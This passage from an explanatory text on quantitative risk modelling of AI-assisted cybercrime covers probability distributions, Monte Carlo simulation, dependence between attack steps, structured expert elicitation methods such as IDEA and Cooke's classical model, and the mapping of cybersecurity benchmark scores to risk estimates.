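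Averaging over the 24 orders also works in dollars, although the steps then differ between orders. The averages are 20%, 29%, 43% and 8%, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

Some factors may fall when criminals use AI, for instance because a clumsy tool slows them down. The cyber paper gives these factors negative shares and scales all the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If one factor doubles and another halves, their shares are 50% and −50% but the total risk is unchanged, so the shares mean little without the overall ratio.

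The factors' shares of the rise also don't show where to spend money on defence. Expected harm is the product of the factors, so a 10% cut in any of them lowers it by 10%. Harm per success accounts for only 8% of the rise, but a cheap way to limit the damage would reduce expected harm as much as an equal percentage cut in the chance of success.

### From a best guess to a distribution

So far each factor has had a single value, but experts supply a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. The analyst has to turn these into a probability distribution.

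For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the Beta distribution, whose density at *x* is proportional to

x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1), for x between 0 and 1

The two parameters α and β set the shape of the beta distribution. It can be narrow or wide and can lean to either side, but it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 0.5, with 90% confidence that the true value is between 0.3 and 0.7. Setting α and β both to 8 fits this almost exactly, with a peak at 0.5 and 5% of the probability beyond each end of the range. Most answers can't be matched this closely, because there are three values to match and only two parameters to adjust, so a computer calculates the closest fit.

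Quantities such as dollars or numbers of attackers have no natural ceiling at 1. For these, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*. Given a most likely value *m*, its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The distribution's minimum and maximum usually lie outside the expert's range, because the expert allowed some chance that the true value falls outside it. The computer adjusts them until the probability inside the range equals the expert's stated confidence.

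Murray and colleagues treat an expert's best guess as the most likely value, since experts tend to report that rather than the average, so it is wrong to put best guesses straight into the risk equation. Suppose an expert's most likely value for the harm is $220,000, with a fitted minimum of $50,000 and maximum of $1 million. The mean is then about $322,000, and using it raises the expected harm with AI from $12.7 million to $18.6 million. Best guesses will usually understate the total when, as here, the maximum is further from the best guess than the minimum is.

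### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying distributions by hand is rarely practical, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the inputs many times and collects the results. The values pass through a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which each has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. In the example, an AI model's score on a capability test would point to the number of actors, the attempts, each step of the attack and the harm, which would all point to the expected harm. One run of the simulation goes as follows:

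1. Pick one of the experts at random, each with the same chance.
2. Set the test score, or draw one if the model's abilities are uncertain.
3. Draw a value for every factor from the distributions that this expert gave for that score.
4. Combine the steps through the gates and multiply the four factors.

After thousands of runs, the results form a distribution. If 5% of them exceed $40 million, the analyst reports a 5% chance that the expected harm is above $40 million.

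Step 1 picks a single expert for the whole run because one person's answers tend to be correlated. Suppose one expert thinks AI makes no difference and gives the baseline values, while another gives the values in the "with AI" column. Their totals are $4 million and $12.7 million, and the average is $8.4 million. If the computer chose an expert afresh for each of the four factors, only one run in eight would match a view that either expert holds. The average would drop to $7.5 million, and the two extremes would become rare. Mixing the experts would hide much of their disagreement. Using one expert per run only partly solves the problem, because each expert's factors still vary separately within the ranges they gave, whereas an expert who is unsure how useful AI is might well be too low on all of them at once.

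Murray and colleagues chose a Bayesian network over a plain fault tree because it can include shared causes and new evidence, although its branches still look like trees. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds. The cyber paper's version is deliberately simple, so it can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds but doesn't hold enough information to work out how success in one step changes the chance of another.

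The result is also easy to misread, because the simulation varies what experts don't know about the factors but leaves out the luck that makes one year worse than the next. Suppose an attack has a one in ten chance of happening each year and would cost $100 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If experts nearly agreed on that figure, the simulation would show a narrow peak at $10 million, even though any actual year would cost either nothing or $100 million. Murray and colleagues say their methodology supports claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage, but as they run it, $Y refers to the average year. To cover particular years, an analyst would need a second simulation inside the first that draws the number of successful attacks and the cost of each. Murray and colleagues mention this extension but left it out to keep the model simple.

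### When one success makes the next more likely

Two steps that each succeed half the time will both succeed a quarter of the time if they are independent. But suppose that half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. Each step still works half the time on average, and the chance of both is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41

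The gap widens quickly with more steps. Three such steps all succeed 36.5% of the time, against 12.5% if they are independent. With ten steps, the figures are 17% and 0.1%. Experts who divide a scenario into many steps can therefore greatly understate the risk if they overlook what the steps have in common.

The AND formula works here if the second step's probability is conditional on passing the first. Attackers who get through the first step are mostly the skilled ones, so their chance at the second step is 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives 0.41. As Anterola and colleagues note, multiplying such conditional probabilities is the chain rule, which holds whether or not the steps are independent. Getting an expert to answer 0.82 is difficult, because someone who pictures an average attacker at every step will answer 0.5.

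Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition each step only on the previous one, and argue in the cyber paper that this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps because an attack fails if any step fails. This is strictly true only if reaching a step means having passed all the earlier ones. Suppose attackers could pass the second step without having passed the first. Those who pass the second then have a 0.82 chance of passing the third, whereas those who have passed both have a 0.89 chance, because passing twice is stronger evidence of skill. Conditioning on the previous step alone would put the probability of passing all the steps at 34% instead of 36.5% for three steps, and at 8% instead of 17% for ten. This could matter in practice because the paper allows the steps in its formula to be in a different order from the attack. An analyst can avoid the problem by telling experts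 to assume that every earlier step has succeeded.

The calculation also simplifies by treating each step as a success or a failure. A real attacker may get in but leave traces, which makes later discovery more likely and may change the cost of recovery. The cyber paper acknowledges that its model misses such partial successes.

### Putting the dependence into the model

If the analyst knows what the steps have in common, the network can include it as a variable. In the example, a variable for the attackers' skill would point to every step. The computer would first draw "skilled" or "unskilled" and then use 0.9 or 0.1 for every step, which gives the correct 0.41. The test score already plays a similar role for the AI's abilities, because a better model helps with several steps at once, but it doesn't account for differences between attackers or between victims.

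Such additions quickly increase the number of probabilities to estimate. If a step depends on ten yes-or-no variables, its full probability table has 1,024 rows, and each needs an estimate. Murray and colleagues leave out some links between factors, and they point out one in particular: the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier crimes presumably attract more people. Suppose AI is either very useful, with 30 actors and a 0.22 chance of success, or not very useful, with 20 actors and a 0.11 chance. If both cases are equally likely, the averages match the table's 25 actors and 0.165 chance. But the expected harm is $13.6 million instead of $12.7 million, because the higher number of actors occurs together with the higher chance of success.

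A copula can express this kind of link when nobody can name the cause. It is a function that joins separate distributions into one. By a result called Sklar's theorem, the joint distribution of several quantities can always take the form

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Each *F*ᵢ describes one quantity on its own, and the copula *C* describes how the quantities vary together. An analyst can keep an expert's ranges for actors and success unchanged and choose a copula that makes high draws of one more likely to occur with high draws of the other. Touzet and colleagues warn that selecting the right copula can be hard. Murray and colleagues did not use copulas in their cyber models.

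Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, considers what to do if no particular copula is defensible. The answer is to calculate the lowest and highest results that any pattern of dependence could produce, known as Fréchet bounds. For two events with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that both happen lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

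Two steps that each have a 0.5 chance of success could therefore both succeed anywhere from never to half the time. If the analyst of the extortion case knew only how often each baseline step succeeds overall, and not how the steps are related, they could only say that the chance of passing all three is between 0 and 0.4, and that the expected harm is between $0 and $16 million a year. In Iskandar's worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave too narrow a range of plausible outcomes.

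The bounds of zero and $16 million show how much of the precision in "$4 million" comes from an assumption about dependence. They are too wide to help much with decisions, and they include patterns that nobody believes, such as attackers who are good at one step always being bad at the next.

Attempts can also depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the chance per attempt doubles to 2% after the first 50, the overall chance rises to 78%.

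### Causes missing from the tree

With a leak term of probability ℓ for causes missing from the tree, the OR formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Its effect depends on where the analyst puts it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the criminals get into the network by a route nobody listed. The probability of the first step rises from 0.5 to 0.525, and the baseline risk rises by 5%, to $4.2 million. If instead there is a 5% chance that the entire extortion succeeds in some unlisted way, the probability of success rises from 0.1 to 0.145, and the baseline risk rises to $5.8 million.

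Leaving the leak term at zero, as Murray and colleagues do, lowers the total and can also exaggerate the uplift. If AI doesn't affect the unlisted 5%, adding it to both columns of the example gives $5.8 million and $15.9 million, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 3.18. But AI might be most useful for the unlisted methods, in which case omitting them would understate the uplift. Data for choosing a leak term is seldom available, but trying a few values would at least show how much the conclusion depends on the tree being complete.

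### Rare, enormous losses

In the example, every successful attack costs $200,000. The average would be the same if 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $100,000 and the remaining one cost $10.1 million. About half of the expected harm would then come from 1% of the successful attacks. An expert who had studied 50 of them would have a 60% chance of having seen no expensive ones, and might then reasonably estimate the average at $100,000. That estimate would put the baseline risk at $2 million, half its true value.

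Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if extreme values are rare but large enough to matter a great deal. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues say that the damage per attack is likely to be fat-tailed. The expected harm includes the extremes in principle, but the experts have to estimate an average that depends on events they may never have seen. Their ranges describe their uncertainty about that average, not how far a single attack might depart from it. The PERT distribution adds to the problem because it gives no probability to values above its maximum. Murray and colleagues considered other distributions for costs, including the log-normal, which has no upper limit, but preferred to use one family throughout.

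They recommend modelling the tail separately. In the example, the analyst could treat the $10.1 million attack as a separate scenario and ask what would have to go wrong for an extortion to cost that much. Experts can discuss that question more usefully than the far end of a curve. Separating the scenario also brings the calculation closer to Kaplan and Garrick's table, in which a rare disaster has its own row.

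### Attackers and defenders respond

The risk equation describes a single year in which nobody reacts to what happens. Suppose the year with AI has gone as in the table. Extortion has become more profitable, so more criminals take it up and there are 30 groups the next year. If nothing else changes, the expected harm rises from $12.7 million to $15.2 million. But companies also respond to the attacks, and better monitoring cuts the attackers' chance of removing the data from 0.55 to 0.4. The expected harm is then $11.1 million with both changes, and would be $9.2 million with better monitoring alone. Whether it rises or falls depends on whether criminals or companies adapt faster.

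In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders. This is plausible for the first months after a model appears but less so over several years, particularly if defenders can use the same model to find their own weaknesses.

An ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. Jackson and colleagues list this as one of the method's limits. The usual workaround is to give each period its own variables, so that profits in one year affect the number of attackers in the next. Each added year then requires estimates of how strongly criminals respond to profits and companies to losses, and there is little data on either. Murray and colleagues estimate only one year, and with so little data they consider a network without time steps a pragmatic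 choice for that period.

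## How experts are asked for probabilities

The extortion example used invented numbers. In a real analysis, records supply some of the baseline, but no record shows what criminals will do with an unreleased AI model, so analysts have to ask experts. Asking them casually works badly. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues list the usual problems in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. People stay too close to the first number they see (anchoring), state ranges that are too narrow, give in to the group, and read the same question in different ways. Structured expert judgement means asking for numbers under a fixed procedure meant to limit such biases and record uncertainty.

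Hemming and colleagues report that age, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. The best guide is a person's record on closely related questions, but analysts seldom have that record. The researchers therefore recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, although a group gains little accuracy beyond 6 to 12 members.

### The IDEA protocol, round by round

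IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Its developers first created it for the Australian government, which wanted better forecasts of threats such as invasive pests, and later refined it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Murray and colleagues chose it for their AI risk models.

In the first round, the experts investigate alone. They can consult any source and talk to anyone except each other. For each quantity, they then answer four questions in this order:

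1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes first so that they think about what could make the value surprisingly low or high before settling on a best guess. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as a range from 0% to 100%. The confidence in question 4 should be at least 50%, since a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range.

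The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence so that the experts can compare them. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level, the new range runs from

B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 criminal groups, with 60% confidence that the number is between 20 and 60. Stretching the range to 90% confidence makes it 15 to 75. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting experts choose a confidence level and then converting their ranges reduced overconfidence. Experts who dislike their converted range can change it in the second round.

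Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question when they ask for the probability of a single event, because people would have to say how confident they are in a degree of belief. Murray and colleagues keep it for probabilities. This is defensible because the chance that a step succeeds can mean a frequency across many attacks, and Kaplan and Garrick also put probabilities on frequencies. But an expert picturing one attack may not know what the question means.

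Between the rounds, the experts receive a graph of everyone's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value that high or that low. The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to help them share evidence and see where they have read the question differently. Each expert then makes a second, private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates.

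In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The mean of their first-round guesses was 10.16, although all but one expert guessed 0.50 or lower. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Most of that improvement must have come from one person correcting one number, but that is still a useful result for a discussion.

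*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a fuller test. Pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion between rounds improved the estimates further. The questions were about natural resources and had answers that could be measured.

### Delphi and the Sheffield method

IDEA is a variant of the older Delphi method. In classic Delphi, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. They never talk to each other, which stops a senior or forceful person from dominating but also prevents anyone from asking what a colleague meant. The rounds continue until the group reaches consensus, which has no fixed definition. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues,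 2024) reports definitions ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority avoids this problem in its version by fixing the number of rounds and combining the final answers mathematically.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims for a group judgement. Each expert first gives an individual estimate with the help of a trained facilitator. The experts then meet, preferably in person, to discuss their differences and settle on one probability distribution. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the discussion would believe, which experts can often answer without giving up their own views.

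SHELF is attractive when each expert knows only part of the subject. In a discussion of AI-assisted crime, someone who studies criminal groups can correct a programmer's assumptions about what those groups want, and the programmer can explain what the AI model can do. But discussion can also lead a group to settle on a narrower range than its evidence supports. Soares and colleagues suggest consensus methods for subjects with little evidence, but advise against them when the purpose is to decide what to research next, because these methods can hide disagreement. Both conditions apply to AI misuse. Murray and colleagues publish their numbers partly so that experts can find exactly where they disagree, so IDEA suits them better than SHELF.

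### Cooke's classical model

An expert can follow any of these procedures faithfully and still be a poor estimator. In 1988, the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a remedy now called the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that analysts mix the questions they care about with test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts already know them or will soon. Each expert's score on the test questions determines how much weight their other answers receive.

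For every question, an expert states three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first value, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance below the third. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers will fall into these bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

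Take two experts who each answer ten test questions:

| | Below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Expert B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

The calibration score starts from the gap between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares *p*:

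D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds zero. For expert A,

D = 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751

The analyst multiplies *D* by twice the number of questions, which gives 15.0, and looks this up in a table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives 0.0018, the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For expert B, *D* is ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105. Twenty times that is 2.1, and the score is 0.55.

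A simpler count supports the verdict on expert A. Six of the ten true answers fell outside this expert's 90% ranges. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in 7,000 such tests.

Calibration alone would favour people who give enormous ranges, so the classical model adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with a margin of 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of that background range that falls in each bin, the score for one question is

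p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's information score is the average over the questions. Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100. Expert A's three values are 40, 50 and 60, so the bins cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the range, and the score is 1.15. Expert B's values are 30, 50 and 70, which gives 0.55. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score.

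Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If all the test questions look like this one, the products are

- expert A: 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002
- expert B: 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30

Expert B therefore gets more than 99% of the weight, although expert A's answers are twice as informative. This is typical because, according to Colson and Cooke, information scores usually vary by a factor of about three within a study, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. An expert thus can't make up for bad calibration by giving more precise answers.

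The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score and gives experts below it no weight. Under these rules, experts get the highest score in the long run by stating what they really believe. A variant changes an expert's weight from question to question, so that someone who is unusually vague about one quantity counts for less on that question. Analysts can also test the combined judgement as if it were another expert and compare it with a combination that weights everyone equally.

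### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which is a strong reason to test them. Overall, performance-weighted combinations of their judgments were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones.

That comparison unfairly favours performance weights if the analyst scores them on the same questions used to set them, as the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008. Cross-validation is fairer. With ten test questions, an analyst might set the weights using eight and score the combination on the other two, then repeat this with different pairs. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes how Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014 for a large collection of past studies, and concludes from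 the results for 62 studies that performance weighting is worthwhile. A similar exercise with the 33 later studies used 80% of the test questions to set the weights, and performance weighting did better in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about once in a thousand times.

Performance weights therefore have an advantage in the fields where people have used them, although they did worse in seven of the 33 studies, and Cooke helped produce much of this evidence.

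The weights are also noisier than they look. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so the scores of such experts spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Two equally good experts might score 0.9 and 0.1, and the first would get nine times the weight of the second. About half the time, one would get at least twice the other's weight by chance. Ten questions also can't reliably identify a moderately overconfident expert. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time has a 38% chance of missing at most once in ten questions.

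Soares and colleagues add that suitable test questions can be hard to find, and that weighting may give the most influence to experts who are well informed but biased. An AI company employee, for instance, might give honest ranges for past crime figures and still play down what the company's next model could do. Weighting by a test about the past would then increase that person's influence on the questions where their bias matters.

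### Mean, median or pooled odds

Most studies weight the experts equally, but "equally" still leaves a choice of formula. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a step succeeds at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 15.6% and the median, or middle answer, is 5%. A third option is to convert each probability to odds, o = p/(1 − p), and take the geometric mean:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

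Here this gives odds of 0.071, or a probability of 6.6%. The rules also react differently when one person changes their mind:

| Rule | Result | Result if the lowest answer is 0.01% instead of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Pooled odds | 6.6% | 2.7% |

The mean is correct if one of the five experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. But the most worried expert can determine most of the result, since the answer of 60% contributes 12 of the 15.6 percentage points. The median is not affected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Using it would have corrected the starfish estimate without any discussion, but using it would also mean ignoring a lone expert who had noticed a danger that the others missed.

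If all five experts learn the same new fact and agree on how strong it is as evidence, Bayes' theorem multiplies each expert's odds by the same factor, and the pooled odds change by that factor too. The analyst can therefore pool the answers first and then update, or the reverse, and get the same result. The mean doesn't have this property. But pooling odds makes the result very sensitive to answers close to 0% or 100%. A single expert who answers 0% forces the group's answer to 0%, whatever the others think.

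The choice of average also mattered in the reactor study, where using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one for the control rods lowered the result several hundredfold. In AI risk, the choice matters most for rare disasters, because experts' answers can differ there by a factor of a hundred or more. An analyst estimating expected harm has good reason to use the mean, since each expert's view then counts in proportion to the harm it implies. Anyone who prefers the median should at least report the mean as well, so that readers can see how much the result depends on outliers.

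Hemming and colleagues usually combine experts' ranges by averaging the lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. If one expert says 1 to 3 and another says 11 to 13, the average is 6 to 8, a range that both experts consider wrong. Murray and colleagues' simulation uses one randomly chosen expert per run, so its results would keep both ranges. Hemming and colleagues like averaging because it is quick and easy to explain, but they acknowledge that cross-validation on 73 expert studies found it performed poorly compared with combining full distributions.

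When answers are picked at random, a few high ones can dominate the average. In Murray and colleagues' study with human experts, the mean total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results.

### Nine experts and a ransomware scenario

For that study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the uplift in one scenario, in which criminals in the middle of RAND's scale use ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten risk factors at each of five levels of AI capability. Every estimate consisted of the four IDEA answers and a written rationale, so each expert gave 400 numbers over two rounds.

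Hemming and colleagues advise against more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so the experts answered in their own time over a longer period. Murray and colleagues reduced the workload a little by leaving out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. As they describe in the methodology paper, they also gave the experts advice on forecasting and some simple calibration exercises. The exercises were only for practice, and the simulation gave all nine experts equal weight. In the discussion, superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, questioned the experts' reasoning.

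Much of the discussion was about people rather than technology. The experts disagreed about whether AI would increase the number of attackers. Some argued that it would not remove the main obstacle to joining a ransomware group, which is winning the trust of criminals who may demand a deposit. Others thought newcomers could work alone, particularly in countries with weak policing, or that existing criminals could switch to ransomware. The experts broadly agreed that AI could save criminals a lot of technical work, but they disagreed about whether criminals would use the time to attempt more attacks, since each one draws attention.

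One of the experts' widest disagreements was over the probability of getting the victim to pay. They could not tell whether an AI model that excels at programming would also negotiate well. Some expected it to find more damaging material in the stolen data or to write better threats in English. Others pointed out that payment often depends on company policy, and that the police have professional negotiators.

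The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, even perfect AI can raise that by only two-thirds, but one expert can expect twice as many attackers and another ten times as many. Closer agreement on the probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts understood those steps better.

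Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. They reasoned that a person who disagrees with equally informed colleagues should be less certain. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the best guess's distance from the average, which would be 1 if more distant guesses always had wider ranges and around 0 if the two were unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so at least one expert was about as sure of guesses far from the average as of those close to it.

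This is weak evidence about quality. The whole group may be far from the truth, and an expert with better information should be confident and differ from the group. The calculation also doesn't adjust the width of a range for the expert's confidence in it, so a range that an expert was 60% sure of counts the same as an equally wide one that the expert was 95% sure of. Large quantities may produce both wide ranges and large distances from the group, which could raise the correlation even if the experts weren't being modest.

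Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure a third as large as the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI capability. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the second expert was tired or believed that better AI would make no difference.

### Test questions for events without precedent

To weight the nine experts with Cooke's method, Murray and colleagues would have needed test questions that resemble the real ones. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which experts projected how common antibiotic resistance would become, and the ten test questions were about the same resistance rates in earlier years. No comparable past data exist for criminals with an AI model better than any available today. An analyst could instead ask how many ransomware attacks an agency will report next quarter,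 or how much an AI model will help the volunteers in an unfinished experiment. But an expert could answer both well and still be wrong about much more capable AI.

Test questions would still identify some bad estimators. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value six times in ten on familiar crime figures, there is little reason to trust that expert's ranges on unfamiliar ones. The tests are less useful for finding experts to rely on, because good results may reflect detailed knowledge of the past that doesn't help with AI.

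Some of the quantities may be impossible for anyone to estimate well. Colson and Cooke advise against expert judgement where a field has no relevant expertise and no related measurements, and note that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. The number of people who will take up a crime depends on behaviour in this way, whereas how often a technical step works is close to something people can measure. The experts' wide disagreement about quantities may therefore accurately reflect how little anyone knows.

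Murray and colleagues also tested whether a cybersecurity reviewer would notice false estimates. They sent the reviewer 12 baseline probabilities, after replacing three with false figures and making up a rationale for each. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a bad number even when it comes with a plausible argument. But the test involved only one person, and the estimates were of crime without AI, which reviewers can compare with actual cases. They have no such cases for estimates of the uplift from AI.

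Suitable experts are also scarce, because few people know both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues discussed using superforecasters as a partial substitute, since they sometimes do as well as specialists. The participants left open whether superforecasters could judge how much an AI model helps with one technical step of an attack. Some researchers are also trying AI models as estimators. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread, which would make experts easier to find.

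With a panel as small as nine, Cooke's method could give one or two people nearly all the weight, partly by luck, so equal weights are a reasonable default. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing each expert's final answers beside the combined figure, and for AI risk this matters more than the choice of formula. Otherwise, a reader of a 15.6% estimate can't tell whether five people roughly agreed on it or one person's answer of 60% raised the combined figure.

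## Tying the estimates to tests of AI capability

The ransomware experts estimated each risk factor at five levels of AI capability. Those levels are useful only if experts can picture what a model at each level can do and testers can tell which level a real model has reached. AI companies already test their models extensively, but they rarely connect the results to harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's scorecard for o1, in which OpenAI rated the model as riskier than its predecessor but didn't estimate the real-world harm the ratings implied.

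A capability is only a hazard, so models with equal scores can pose very different risks. If two models each solve 60% of a set of security exercises but criminals can access only one, the other cannot help them. Even the accessible model adds little risk if it is good only at things criminals can already do.

A risk indicator is a measurable sign, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems), that the analyst uses to estimate a risk factor. Experts estimate the factor in advance for each score, for example the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. When a new model appears, testers supply its score and the analyst looks up the estimate.

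Analysts can also use indicators other than benchmarks. Uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI, come much closer to measuring what the analyst wants to know. Specialists can also try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model (red-teaming), and organisations can report real incidents. Murray and colleagues still rely on benchmarks in the methodology paper. Uplift studies and red-teaming are expensive, and their results apply only to the model tested, which a newer one soon replaces. There are too few reports of incidents involving AI.

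### The hardest task a model can solve

Experts find it hard to reason about a benchmark score of "55%". Murray and colleagues therefore describe a single benchmark task and ask experts what value a risk factor would have if this were the hardest task a model could solve. This means that the model succeeds at the task more than nine times in ten, also solves the easier tasks, and usually fails at harder ones. The experts should consider what else such a model could do, because a criminal would not need to solve the benchmark task itself.

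The experts answer the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each risk factor, the analyst plots the experts' estimates of its value against task difficulty and draws a curve through the points. The analyst can then use the curves to estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

The method assumes that models master tasks in order of difficulty. A model that solves a hard task but fails an easy one has no clear place on the curve. This matters because benchmark results usually come as percentages. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues convert a model's score of 55% on 40 tasks into a single task, which they assume is the hardest it can solve. The conversion is exact only if the model solved the 22 easiest tasks and none of the others.

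### Choosing the benchmark and ranking its tasks

Murray and colleagues have three main criteria for a benchmark. The best models must still score well below the maximum, researchers must accept the benchmark as a good measure, and its tasks must resemble the step in the scenario. For convenience, they also want realistic, self-contained tasks that they can rank by difficulty, and scoring that doesn't rely on another AI model, because old and new scores wouldn't be comparable if that model changed. They looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Many of the rest used multiple-choice questions or AI graders.

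One of the two is Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions in which contestants search for a hidden piece of text. It measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranges from a few minutes to about a day. This measure is objective but imperfect, since a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult.

The other is BountyBench, which contains 40 real software weaknesses from programmes that pay people to report them. The size of the payment was a poor guide to difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by giving each a difficulty score, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, which in effect adds up each task's positions. A task that comes third, fifth, fourth and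 fourth has a total of 16 and ranks as easier than one with a total of 20. A security expert then ranked some of the tasks by hand as a check.

Murray and colleagues choose the five tasks that the experts see by taking tasks at even intervals along the ranking. If two require much the same skills, they replace one with a neighbouring task.

### The March 2025 pilot

Murray and colleagues first tried the method on one step of one scenario, in which a cybercrime group has gained access to a large company and tries to develop and install malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. Experts in the new study estimated how a model that could solve each of five Cybench tasks would change that figure.

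The researchers invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, and seven answered all the questions. They worked in two groups and spent 15 minutes on each task: seven and a half to read about it and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and the rest to revise. The researchers later discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The average final estimates of the remaining five were:

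| Fastest human team's time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

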